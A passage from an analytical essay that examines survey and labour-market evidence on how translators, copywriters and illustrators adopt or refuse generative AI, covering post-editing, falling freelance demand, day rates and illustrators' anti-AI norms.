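Few translators were using generative AI when Jiménez Crespo found that nobody had to use it. Lesznyák reports that AI use was around 10% in the 2024 European Language Industry Survey (ELIS). In the ELIS report a year later, it had risen to 43% among independent professionals and 34% among language companies. Jiménez Crespo's finding describes an early stage of adoption and may no longer hold.

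Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025. Of about 2,750 members, 499 started the survey and 175 completed it, and partial responses were also counted. The researchers describe clients insisting on AI tools as a recurring experience. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from original translation towards post-editing or revision.

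Their question about clients was whether any client now insisted on AI-based tools or specified which tools the translator must use. A translator could answer yes if only one of her twenty clients did so, or if a client left the use of AI up to her but allowed only one secure program. The answers show that clients intervene in translators' choice of tools, but not how many translators would lose their livelihood by refusing.

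Of the 197 people who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were considering it, 52.8% were not and 17.8% were undecided. Respondents might want to leave because they dislike post-editing or because they have too little work of any kind, and only the first reason concerns adoption. Those who answered may also have been unusually worried. The survey took about 45 minutes, and more than a third of the people who answered its opening questions did not answer this one.

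Quebec's translators also had reason to think salaried jobs would be harder to find. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's major employer of translators, had announced that it would cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030. Freelancers could no longer count on leaving agency work for a job there.

The 2026 European survey gave a more hopeful account of freelancers. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (Chartered Institute of Linguists, UK, 2026) summarised the results as freelancers coming to terms with new realities. The survey's panellists discussed responses that included learning to use AI, finding direct clients, specialising in higher-value work and selling other language services. Not all of these are ways of adopting AI, and a translator may look for direct clients or specialise precisely to avoid post-editing.

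### Fewer jobs to fall back on

Translators can refuse post-editing more easily if they can find other work, and machine translation seems to have been reducing the supply of such work since well before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation program as an app. *Lost in translation* (2025), their summary for VoxEU, reports that greater use of Google Translate was associated with a decline in translator employment.

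A comparison like this can mislead, because places where many people use Google Translate may differ in other ways. A city with many recent immigrants, for example, might have both more app users and more jobs for translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people use the app but should have no other effect on translators' jobs. If employment is lower where this factor raises app use, the app is more likely to be the cause. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where the app should have made no difference. Both methods supported their finding.

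They also found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign language skills in other occupations. Demand fell for every language they investigated, including Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. This drop matters for translators because another job that uses their languages is one of the more acceptable alternatives to post-editing.

Comparing local labour markets is an awkward way to study translation. A translator in Denver may work for a company in Boston, and she could lose her job because the company uses Google Translate, even if use of the app in Denver stays the same. The comparison also cannot show by itself how many jobs were lost nationally. And because the study is about displacement, it does not show how many of the remaining translators became post-editors, or whether they wanted to.

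More recent trends point the same way. According to the Financial Times, translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wages are consistently below the national average for the first time. These figures cover only employees. For freelancers, the newspaper cites the Oxford Internet Institute's index of online work, in which new translation projects on major marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of either decline AI caused. Whatever the cause, a freelancer who could afford to turn down an agency's offer in 2021 might find it much harder to do so in 2026.

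### What happened to translators who refused?

Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they were refusing to post-edit. The newspaper reported that as they left the market, people with less skill and experience took their place. It also reported that more companies were beginning to drop the human check because they were increasingly satisfied with the machine's translation.

This account comes from a journalist who interviewed translators for a book, and it includes no data on how many left, who replaced them or how many companies stopped checking. Testing this properly would require following the translators on agencies' lists for several years and recording who refused post-editing, what work they did next and who took the jobs they turned down.

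The ITI survey gives some reason to doubt that refusing post-editing usually ends in leaving the profession. Two-thirds of respondents expected to remain translators for at least five years, and Sakamoto and colleagues found no significant relationship between expecting to stay and willingness to post-edit. If refusers were generally leaving, the least willing translators should have been less likely to expect to stay. Perhaps many of them had stopped working for agencies but kept their direct clients. But the survey recorded intentions in 2024, and some may have changed their minds since.

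Of the 212 people who answered an open question about what affected their working lives, 30 said they were thinking of changing careers. Thirteen of the 30 mentioned low rates or income, and ten mentioned too little work. One translator with 23 years' experience wrote that the role had become "financially unviable". The alternatives people named included language teaching, copywriting, retail and analysing language for AI developers.

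There is also some evidence against the claim that companies are dropping human checks. *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025*, by the translation company RWS, describes a survey in which 90–98% of respondents who used machine translation or large language models did at least some post-editing. RWS has a commercial interest in human review, and "some" post-editing could mean anything from glancing at a few pages to checking every sentence. So the survey doesn't rule out a gradual reduction in checking, even if few companies have stopped entirely.

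If the Financial Times is right about who replaces translators who refuse, refusing can protect a translator from work she dislikes but puts little pressure on the agency to improve its terms. The agency can offer the job to someone less experienced, or perhaps use no translator at all. To pressure the agency, enough translators would have to refuse at once to leave it short of people it was willing to use, and that gets harder each time a company drops the human check.

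### Willing users

Plenty of translators use these tools without complaint. In Quebec, over a quarter of respondents felt positive about AI in their profession, slightly more than the share who felt negative. Among 114 members of the Belgian translators' federation, 85% used AI, according to The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (2025). Just over a third of the Belgian group lost turnover in 2024, partly because clients were switching to AI services, while just under a third gained. The 85% may include translators who used AI because they felt they had to keep up, so it doesn't show how many wanted to.

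The enthusiasts in the ITI survey included both experienced translators and newcomers. A translator with 35 years' experience called technology "a tool, not a threat", and a respondent with a year and a half of experience felt extremely confident about the field's future. Sakamoto and colleagues describe respondents with such a positive outlook as a small minority, so these comments show that willing adopters exist but not that they are typical.

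Other translators reject AI, and some still have enough work. CIOL quotes one who thinks using AI responsibly means not using it and intends to "stick to resistance". In a separate CIOL poll of its members, nearly a third of respondents were optimistic about 2026. One freelance translator and interpreter had no gaps in their schedule in 2025. This doesn't show whether they avoided AI, but it does show that demand had not collapsed for everybody.

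Machine translation has also spread more slowly than many people assumed. Lesznyák compares its reported use in the ELIS surveys with popular and academic estimates.

| ELIS edition | Reported use of machine translation | Popular and academic estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 30% | More than 50% |
| 2024 | 40% | 60% |
| 2025 | More than 50% | 63% |

She also reports that interviews with experts at the high end of the market found far less machine translation and post-editing than the researchers had expected. Standard human translation fell from 41% of the services clients requested from language companies in 2021 to 31% in 2022, then rose by one point in 2023. Other services, such as technical writing, marketing and multimedia, took up the lost share in 2022. Post-editing stood at 12% that year and 16% the next, so in 2023 clients still requested human translation about twice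 as often as post-editing. But reported use of machine translation rose with each edition, and the ELIS figures Lesznyák gives stop in 2025. The figures are better evidence that translators had some freedom to refuse a few years ago than that they have it now.

Much of the disagreement about whether translators want AI may come from conflating optional AI suggestions with post-editing machine drafts. Jiménez-Crespo and Rodríguez (2025), in *Is it AI or PE that worry translation professionals*, found that translators' main concerns about an AI-driven future were still the old ones about post-editing, quality and control over the final text. Several translators in Jiménez-Crespo's survey welcomed AI suggestions, provided that they could write the translation themselves and turn the suggestions off. The same translator might choose to ask a chatbot for three ways to render an idiom, but resent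 an agency for sending her a finished draft to edit at half her usual rate. A survey that asks only whether she uses AI would count both as adoption, even though she does the second only because she needs the money.

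## Why do most copywriters use AI when most would erase it?

Copywriters are more likely than post-editors to start using AI without being told to. In ProCopywriters' 2026 survey, 74% of respondents used it and 35% said someone obliged them to. If both percentages cover the same people, at least 39% used it without being obliged to. Yet most respondents would press a button to erase AI from the world.

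### What the percentages show

ProCopywriters invited anyone who wrote commercial copy for the UK market to complete an anonymous survey that it estimated would take about 20 minutes (*Survey 2026*, 2026). People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to spend that time, so the sample could differ from the profession as a whole. The table compares the results with those of two earlier ProCopywriters surveys, *Copywriter Survey 2024* (2024) and *What's it like to be a copywriter?*, which covers 2025.

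| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 422 | 474 | 573 |
| Use generative AI | 59% | 69% | 74% |
| Say someone obliges them to use it | – | 19% | 35% |
| Would erase it | – | 54% | 64% |
| Median freelance day rate | about £400 | £430 | £440 |

ProCopywriters' launch post gives 45% as the share of copywriters who would have pressed the button to erase AI in 2025, and reports a 19-point rise in a year. But the survey page gives the 2025 figure as 54%, as does *Why are day rates rising in an age of AI?* (van der Luijt, 2025), an article on that year's results. Someone may have swapped the digits. The rise was probably 10 points, which is still a lot for one year.

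Since only 26% of respondents did not use AI in 2026, at least 38% must both use it and want to erase it, which is just over half of users. The same calculation for 2025 gives at least 23% of respondents, or a third of users. In 2026, the share of users who would erase AI could be from 51% to 86%. If users and non-users were equally keen to erase it, the share would be 64%. Users are probably less keen than non-users, so the share is most likely between 51% and 64%.

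The percentages don't show whether the copywriters who would erase AI are the ones whose clients and bosses insist on it. The 35% who are obliged to use AI could all be among the 36% who would leave it alone, or they could all be among the 64% who would erase it.

Obligation cannot be the whole explanation. At least 38% of respondents use AI and would erase it, but only 35% said that anyone obliged them to use it. So at least 3%, or roughly 17 people, use AI without being obliged to and would erase it. If ProCopywriters asked only AI users about obligation, the 35% would be 26% of all respondents, and the minimum would rise to 12%. Some of these people may still have adopted AI involuntarily, because of falling fees.

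Between 2025 and 2026, the share of writers who reported an obligation to use AI rose by 16 percentage points, but the share who used it rose by only 5. If the two samples are comparable, most of the writers who became obliged to use AI that year had probably used it already. Some may be like Marek, the invented translator whose agency required him to use a chatbot he already liked. Others may have used a chatbot to suggest headlines before a client wanted it to draft everything. The survey would count both groups as users in both years, although the second group had lost some control over their work.

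### Willing users with objections

ProCopywriters says it does not know why so many people would press the button, but suggests their objections might be environmental, ethical or cultural. When it asked members for comments, the copywriter Mary Whitehouse said she would not press it, but would make people pass a spelling, grammar and creative writing test before they could use AI.

A larger survey, Gotham Ghostwriters' *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025), shows that people who are enthusiastic about using AI at work can also have serious objections to it. Gotham, an American ghostwriting agency, paid for the survey, and the author and analyst Josh Bernoff ran it in August and September 2025. The 1,190 writing professionals who answered included copywriters, journalists, ghostwriters and editors. Bernoff classed 15% of them as advanced users, who used AI every day and for at least six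 kinds of task each week. Of these, 61% were very or extremely concerned about AI firms training their software on copyrighted text without permission, 63% about AI making writing blander, and 52% about the energy and water it consumed.

A writer with these worries has a reason to want AI gone but little reason to stop using it herself. If she stopped, AI's electricity use would hardly change, and she would have to come up with headlines without its help. One writer who used AI weekly told Gotham Ghostwriters that it was "Bad for humanity on basically every level." If this writer would still use AI when no client or rival did, their adoption is voluntary, even if their objection is sincere.

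Other objections are about money, and wanting to erase AI for these reasons could be a sign of a collective trap. Of the advanced users, 62% were very or extremely concerned about employers laying off writers in the belief that AI could replace them. A writer with this worry might use AI to keep her own job and also want everyone to lose access to it. ProCopywriters' percentages don't separate writers like her from those worried about electricity, so they can't show how many copywriters are in a trap.

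Among staff in companies and larger agencies, two-thirds also told Gotham Ghostwriters that they had decided for themselves to use AI, while 19% said managers had suggested it and 14% said managers had required it. That 14% is far below ProCopywriters' 35% for 2026 but fairly close to its 19% for 2025, when Gotham Ghostwriters ran its survey. The two questions also differ, because ProCopywriters counted clients and colleagues as well as employers.

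Advanced users, who used AI most heavily, liked it the most but also reported the most pressure to work faster. Among them, 37% said managers or clients expected them to produce more in the same time with AI, compared with 16% of non-users. Perhaps they took up AI because of the pressure, or perhaps their managers or clients saw how fast they had become and asked for more.

### Do writers come to like AI by using it?

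Among advanced users, 57% thought AI was a positive force for the writing profession, compared with 3% of people who used it rarely or never. Bernoff also scored every respondent on how much they used AI and how they felt about it. The correlation between the two scores was 0.7, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But only 13% of respondents had more positive than negative feelings about AI on his scale.

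Some writers may have come to like AI by using it. Three-quarters of users said it made them more productive, and they estimated the improvement at 31% on average. Among freelancers and people in small agencies, a quarter of advanced users said AI had raised their income, compared with only 1% of non-users, but 31% of advanced users said it had lowered their income.

Many writers had probably made up their minds about AI before they tried it. A speechwriter who never used AI called it a "sociopathic plagiarism machine", and someone who believes that is unlikely to become a daily user. Trying AI can also put people off. One copy editor had tested it a few times, found it unreliable and now used it rarely, and so would probably count as a non-user in Bernoff's classification. If many writers tried AI and gave it up, the remaining users would be those who liked it, even if using it had not improved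 anyone's opinion.

The kind of work matters too. Advanced users made up 26% of content marketing writers but only 2% of copy editors. If AI is better at suggesting ideas for blog posts than at catching misplaced commas, content marketers have more reason both to use it and to like it. Advanced users had a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for non-users, but they may have had better-paid kinds of jobs to begin with. Gotham Ghostwriters advises writers to "lean in" to AI partly because of such income differences.

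In ProCopywriters' surveys, the share of copywriters using AI and the share who would erase it both rose between 2025 and 2026. This counts against the idea that people generally come to like AI by using it. People who chose AI may have grown fonder of it while those who felt they had to use it came to resent it, or the second survey may just have attracted angrier people. Following the same writers for several years would help to distinguish these explanations. Gotham Ghostwriters (2026) has started a second survey, with results due early in 2027, but comparing its two surveys can show whether individual writers changed their minds only if many of the same people answer both.

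A single scale from hostile to friendly may also be too simple. NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026) describes a survey of 403 professional writers by Rama Adithya Varanasi and colleagues. Writers who treated AI as a rival tended to report long-term career benefits, but the researchers concluded that writers also needed to collaborate with it. A copywriter who uses AI every day and wants to beat it would be hard to place on Bernoff's scale.

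### What happened to the demand for freelance writing?

Copywriters might use AI despite their objections because they can see demand for their work falling. Most of the evidence on this comes from websites where freelancers apply for short jobs posted by clients. Hui and his co-authors explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that AI should affect these markets sooner than ordinary employment. An employee's job combines many tasks, and AI may take over only some of them, but a client who wants one blog post can decide not to hire anyone.

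The main study in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing websites, from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared how work changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for freelancers who wrote, edited or proofread and for those in less exposed occupations, and attributed the difference to ChatGPT. Relative to the other group, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%.

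The loss was small in dollar terms. The average freelancer in the study started a job every two or three months and earned around $200 a month on the site, so 5.2% comes to about $10 a month. That may be too low, because the researchers collected profiles in April 2023 and could not see anyone who had already closed an account. It may also overstate the total income lost, because some writers could have found work elsewhere. Clients also had only five months to get used to ChatGPT.

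Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted the jobs clients advertised rather than the jobs freelancers got. They used well over a million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a leading freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21% compared with posts for work that AI could not do as easily, such as video editing. In an article for Imperial College London, Zhu put the fall at 30% for writing alone. The paper also found that the shortage of posts increased competition among freelancers.

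This fall of 30% is much larger than the 2% that Hui and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Clients may have stopped advertising many small jobs that would have gone to newcomers or to nobody, while established freelancers kept most of their regular work. The studies also used different comparison groups. Demirci and colleagues counted data entry among the safer jobs. If AI had already begun to reduce data entry work, the true effect on writing would be larger than they estimated.

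The researchers disagree about who lost most. Zhu suspects that AI replaced the simpler and shorter jobs. Hui and colleagues looked at freelancers' past earnings, reviews, hourly rates and other signs of quality, and found no evidence that better freelancers were protected. They found "suggestive" evidence that the best freelancers lost more than the rest, and wondered whether AI had narrowed the gap between them and weaker competitors. Both could be right if even the best freelancers earned some of their money from simple jobs.

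The publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), was much more definite, quoting Hui as saying that each 1% of extra past earnings brought a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. Taken literally, this figure means that a writer who used to earn 10% more than another would lose about 15% more of her income. That is hard to believe when the average loss was 5.2%, so the paper's cautious wording is a better guide.

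These studies cover the first months after ChatGPT's release, but writing jobs kept declining. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that posts for content writing on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Its share of all posts then dropped from about 1.8% to 1.3% within a year. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations in their sample, so many people were evidently asking ChatGPT for the kind of text that clients used to commission.

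Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, emphasise that AI does not simply replace freelancers. Work that was common on ChatGPT tended to lose ground on Upwork while other work gained it, a pattern that 43 of 63 categories of work fitted. Their figures are descriptive, and they do not try to separate AI from other causes. But the figures start in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they leave out any jobs that disappeared in its first weeks.

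These studies are evidence of displacement, but none recorded whether the freelancers used AI themselves. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) asked 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh about both. Nine of them worked in marketing and writing. Twenty-one of the 30 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both. Most of the 16 thought it would replace somebody else, such as beginners or people in another field, and several saw keeping up with AI as the way to stay safe. Hasan calls this an "adoption bind", because each freelancer adopts AI for protection while clients' and competitors' use of the same tools lowers what the work pays.

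One freelancer Hasan interviewed, who worked in search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said clients justified low offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." A client can say this without having tried it, so a freelancer's price could fall even if none of her rivals used AI. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, and nobody said their own use of AI had lowered what they were paid. Hasan therefore presents the bind as a proposition to test.

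Some copywriters have ended up in much the same position as post-editors. Brian Merchant collected accounts from 12 copywriters who had lost work to AI. *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025) quotes one who went from feeling valued to being "someone who edits AI". Merchant's series is called *AI Killed My Job*, so it attracted people with bad experiences.

### Why did day rates rise?

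The median freelance day rate in ProCopywriters' surveys rose by 10% in two years, though one might expect copywriters to charge less if AI was taking their work. The 2024 report also gives a mean rate of £440, which can make it look as though rates didn't change, but a few very expensive writers can pull a mean well above the median.

Van der Luijt hypothesises that clients have tried AI, seen its limits and become willing to pay for strategy and judgement. He points out that copywriters were training in content strategy and consultancy, which are harder to automate. The surveys don't test his hypothesis, because they don't show whether the same writers were charging more for this kind of work.

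The median can also rise without anyone raising their rates. Suppose five copywriters charge £200, £300, £400, £500 and £600 a day, so the median is £400. If the cheapest one leaves the profession, the median of the remaining four is £450. ProCopywriters' sample grew over these two years, but it could still have lost cheaper writers while gaining more established ones.

Alternatively, the low-paid jobs may have disappeared while the writers stayed. Zhu reports that pay rose very slightly for the writing and coding jobs that clients still advertised after ChatGPT, and she suspects it rose because the simplest jobs had gone. For example, a copywriter who used to charge £250 a day for product descriptions and £450 for campaigns would now quote only the £450 rate, even though she charged no more for campaigns than before. This fits van der Luijt's observation that copywriters are doing more strategic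 work, but it is a much less encouraging explanation.

A day rate also doesn't show how many days of work a copywriter gets, or whether that is enough. At the median rate of £440 a day, a freelancer would earn the median freelance income of £33,000 in 75 days. This is a rough estimate, because some freelancers worked part-time or charged by the project, and the person with the median income may not charge the median rate.

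Day rates can rise even while prices fall, as they do on Cochrane's treadmill, because AI can change how much a writer produces in a day. Suppose a copywriter used to charge £400 a day and write two web pages, so each page cost her client £200. With AI, she charges £440 and writes four, so each page costs £110. Her day rate has risen by 10%, while the price per page has fallen by 45%. A rival who refuses AI and writes two pages a day would have to charge £220 a day to match her price.

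## Why have many illustrators refused AI, and what does refusal cost?

Most of the copywriters who would get rid of AI if they could still use it, but many illustrators who dislike it do not. Of the 378 visual artists that Jiang and colleagues surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 88% never used it to make images. Even so, 80% believed they were competing with it, and 54% said it had reduced their income.

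### How common is refusal?

The 85% figure is probably too high for the profession as a whole. Most respondents (343) answered posts that artists in the first author's social network had shared on sites such as Bluesky and Discord. The other 35 came through flyers at an artists' convention and requests passed on by trusted artists. Applicants from social media had to show a portfolio or other proof that they were professionals, but this didn't correct for who saw the posts or chose to respond. An illustrator who happily uses Midjourney is less likely to follow the people who shared the link, or to spend time answering an unpaid survey about what AI has done to her workplace. Among respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 92% disliked it strongly.

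Surveys by companies that sell to creative workers show very different results. May (2026) reports in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* that 58% of the 1,033 creatives surveyed by Envato, a vendor of creative tools, used AI every day. In the largest of Adobe's groups, most people used it at least weekly. Both companies surveyed many kinds of creative workers, so their figures don't show how many illustrators use AI. A survey by the Freelance League of Japan fell in between, with 62.9% of respondents neither using AI tools nor planning to, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*.

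Posting records provide some evidence that doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, collected every post from two years on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga-style art. In October 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. Of about 675,000 illustrators who had posted before the launch, only 0.49% later posted mostly AI images. That figure doesn't count anyone who used AI for a rough sketch and drew the final picture by hand. Most of the illustrators were also hobbyists with no income to protect, and the data stop in March 2023. Still, the finding suggests that slow adoption among established illustrators extended well beyond the circles that Jiang and colleagues reached.

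### Clients who don't want AI

Some artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey had tried image generators and given up because the results were unusable. That reason may weaken as the tools improve. Others objected to how companies had trained the generators, which seems to be an almost universal objection among illustrators. The Association of Illustrators' British survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, drew 549 responses in 2026. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reports in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) that 98% of respondents thought AI companies should get permission before training on copyrighted illustrations.

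Most copywriters use AI despite having similar objections, so principle can't fully explain why many illustrators refuse it. Illustrators also have clients who tell them not to use it. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, the pressure to adopt AI came mostly from employers, who thought it was more efficient, while freelancers' clients often discouraged it because they worried about copyright, quality or their own reputation. Some clients also didn't want their confidential material put into an AI system. One illustrator's publishing clients strongly enforced a ban, while advertising clients were more relaxed.

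This fits poorly with the claim that competition makes people adopt AI. Freelancers compete for every job, so they should feel more pressure than salaried staff if the pressure came mainly from rivals' use of AI. However, the employers who push AI may be responding to their own competitors.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it sounds because it comes mainly from written comments. The multiple-choice answers show only that encouragement, discouragement and neither were about equally common. Artists also choose their clients. One illustrator had "a somewhat curated clientele", many of whom came partly because the illustrator did not use AI. For artists like this, refusing AI may have attracted clients who oppose it, rather than the clients' opposition leading the artist to refuse.

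### How the norm is enforced

An illustrator who uses AI can lose work if anyone finds out. One told Jiang and colleagues that using it was "a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors would blacklist the artist immediately. Another said that most conventions ban AI images from the area where artists sell their work. Parts of the profession therefore already have what they would need to enforce an agreement to give up AI.

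These penalties can also restrict illustrators who would like to use AI. Suppose an illustrator would use Midjourney for backgrounds but fears losing every publisher she works for. On Olsaretti's account, her refusal is involuntary because she refrains for lack of an acceptable alternative. Low adoption among illustrators therefore does not prove that each of them is free to choose. However, Jiang and colleagues' respondents disliked AI so much that few of them can have been in this position.

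Buyers enforce the norm too. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese community in which people pay artists to draw fictional characters, often ones they invented. Members expect artists to oppose AI publicly, and pay extra for work they believe a person made. Someone who suspects an artist of using AI can challenge her to an *AI duidu*, or drawing bet. Both sides often hand money to an intermediary, sometimes two or three times the price of the commission. The artist then draws a new picture to the accuser's specification on a livestream, and members vote on whether she made the disputed picture without AI.

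A livestream can show that an artist is skilled enough to have drawn the earlier picture, but not that she drew it. The suspicion that starts a bet is not very reliable either. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12,500 people could tell AI images from human ones only about 62% of the time. In the bets that their 17 interviewees had taken part in, the accuser won every case that reached a verdict, and participants cancelled many of the others. That may partly reflect who agreed to talk, since eleven had been accusers and only three had been accused artists. One of the three later reported cyberbullying to the police.

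This suspicion also affects artists who have never used AI. One respondent in Jiang and colleagues' survey now records the making of most pieces in case someone falsely accuses them of using it. Some artists who do use AI may keep quiet about it. May reports that over half of the creatives in Envato's survey did not tell clients they used AI. If an illustrator can secretly use AI and still charge for handmade work, refusers have to compete with someone who works faster at the same price, which could make it harder to keep refusing.

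### AI in the brief

An illustrator who never uses an image generator may still have to work from AI images. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, 62% had received AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board, a collection of pictures showing what the client has in mind. Clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI image, which is close to post-editing. One 3D artist who doesn't use image generators told Jiang and colleagues about having to "springboard off" clients' AI images. Software updates also bring AI into illustrators' work.

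The 36% may overstate how many illustrators copied AI art for clients. 新京报 describes them as illustrators whom clients had asked to do this, and some may have refused. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports the same figure as the share whom clients had hired to do it. Neither account gives the number of such jobs or says what happened to illustrators who turned them down. The 36% would include someone who redrew one AI picture in a year of ordinary commissions as well as someone who did little else.

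The Association wanted evidence for its campaigns and for talks with government. In its invitation, it mentioned reduced fees and unauthorised use of artists' work and asked people to pass the survey on, so illustrators harmed by AI had more reason to respond. But it also asked for answers from people AI had not affected, and the results are not uniformly bleak. Only 31% reported pressure to accept lower fees, half as many as reported AI images in briefs, and 27% reported shorter deadlines.

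### What refusers lose

In the same survey, 46% of illustrators said they had lost work because a client chose AI, up from 32% in 2025. Among those who knew they had lost work and could estimate its value, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over twelve months, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% reported losing work, compared with 36% of the others. The Association warned that a weak economy and shrinking creative budgets had also contributed to the losses. Gallup describes research on national data that found little evidence so far of a broad fall in artists' earnings.

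Not all of this lost income should be counted as a cost of refusing AI. If a magazine generates a picture instead of commissioning one, illustrators who use AI lose the job too. The cost of refusal is the difference between what an illustrator earns without AI and what she would earn with it, which the survey didn't measure.

Kim and colleagues' study of Pixiv shows how AI can hurt artists whose established rivals have hardly adopted it. They compared illustrators with comic artists before and after NovelAI's launch. The generator was much less useful for comics because it could not reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. In November 2022, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics. Both groups' uploads had followed similar trends before the launch, and site-wide changes should have affected both, so a gap that opened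 afterward was probably due to AI.

Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The relative fall was 14.3% for illustrators who mostly linked their posts to sites where they sold work, partly because comic artists who sold their work became more active after the launch. The most prolific 1% of illustrators posted about 15% less, while the less prolific half posted about 7% more.

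Each illustration also attracted roughly 30% fewer bookmarks, again relative to comics. Bookmarks matter because artists on Pixiv turn attention into paid subscriptions and commissions. An earlier study of the site, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), found that engagement with established creators had held steady. Both results could be right if comics gained attention while illustrations stayed level, because Kim and colleagues measured only the difference between comics and illustrations.

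Illustrators might also have posted less because they were demoralised, or because they didn't want AI companies to train on their pictures. To test whether competition mattered, Kim and colleagues compared franchises such as Pokémon and *Genshin Impact*. For each franchise, they divided the number of AI illustrations newcomers posted per month after the launch by the number of illustrations everyone posted per month before it. Their results imply that where this ratio was 0.5, illustrators' uploads fell about 7% further than in a franchise with no AI images, and bookmarks per picture fell about 45% further. The link with bookmarks is strong, but the link with uploads is weak and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.075).

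Illustrators who worked in the most affected areas changed what they posted. The 15% who were most exposed to AI through the franchises they drew began to draw a wider range of them, such as by adding *Naruto* after drawing only Pokémon. Those who had relied most on descriptive tags popular with AI users cut their use of these tags from about 20% to 18%. This drop is small, and an artist can remove a tag without changing the picture.

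On Pixiv, illustrators who joined after the launch posted almost 90% of the AI images, and the newcomers who used AI posted about ten times as often as established illustrators. The established illustrators lost attention to newcomers, but almost none of them switched to AI in response, so Cochrane's treadmill, on which established sellers adopt a tool one after another, doesn't describe Pixiv very well. They could hold out partly because few of them depended on Pixiv for money.

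### What would they gain by using it?

*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 219 professional and student artists each illustrated two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each picture. All of them drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 could use an image generator, while the other 51 again worked without AI. The artists filmed their work, and experts who didn't know which pictures involved AI scored each picture from 0 to 100 as it stood at 15-minute intervals.

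AI made the artists who used it much faster at first. After 15 minutes their pictures scored 53 on average, a level that had taken them an hour without AI. But after an hour with AI, further work added almost nothing, while pictures made without it kept improving for about two hours. Among artists who used the full 150 minutes, pictures made with and without AI no longer differed clearly in quality.

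Many artists stopped early when they had access to AI. Access cut the average time by 24 minutes, and 77% spent less time on the second picture than on the first. Without AI, most had worked until the time limit, but with it a second group finished after about an hour, when extra effort stopped bringing any benefit. Chen and colleagues conclude that a significant number sacrificed quality to save time, because 36% produced a worse picture with AI and most of these had worked for less time.

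That 36% is weaker evidence that AI made the work worse than it looks. Even if AI had made no difference, around half of the artists would probably have scored lower on their second picture, because people do better on some pictures than on others. By subtraction, about 47% worked for less time and still did at least as well as before. Average quality rose slightly, though that could be chance. The evidence that artists stop when AI makes further effort less rewarding is much stronger than the evidence that their work gets worse as a result.

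Artists who stopped early did so almost entirely by choice. Using the generator was optional, and 21% of the artists with access to it did not use it. The basic fee and the deadline were the same either way. Prizes of up to 10,000 yuan for the best pictures did create some rivalry, and an artist might have used AI because she expected others to. But the prizes rewarded quality, which gave her a reason to keep working rather than stop early.

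A paying client could make the same decision less free. In an invented example, an illustrator charges £150 for a picture that takes her 150 minutes, or £60 an hour. If AI lets her finish an acceptable version in an hour and the fee stays the same, she can stop there and earn £150 an hour, or keep polishing for the full 150 minutes and still earn £60 an hour. If the client cuts the fee to £60 because the job now takes an hour, she has to stop after an hour to keep her old rate. Working the full 150 minutes would earn her £24 an hour.

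### How illustration differs from translation

Post-editors can refuse a machine draft only by refusing the job. Illustrators' clients also send AI drafts, but many seem to do so only to show what they have in mind. The illustrator can look at the picture and draw her own. She loses some influence over the composition, but her method and most of her working time stay the same, so the client has less of an excuse to halve the fee.

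Illustrators don't always have more say over their pay than translators do. An artist who sells private commissions can name her price, but a book publisher often makes an offer. Lisa Sheehan says in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* that she was getting around £450 for cover art fifteen years ago and that some publishers now offer her £350. AI can't be the main cause of fees stagnating for that long. More recently, 57% of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey said their individual bargaining power had declined. Cowan (2026) reports in *Illustrator pricing in 2026* that only 21% of 380 illustrators felt fairly paid. Still, no client in these surveys closely resembles the large translation agency that switches everyone on its list to a cheaper way of working.

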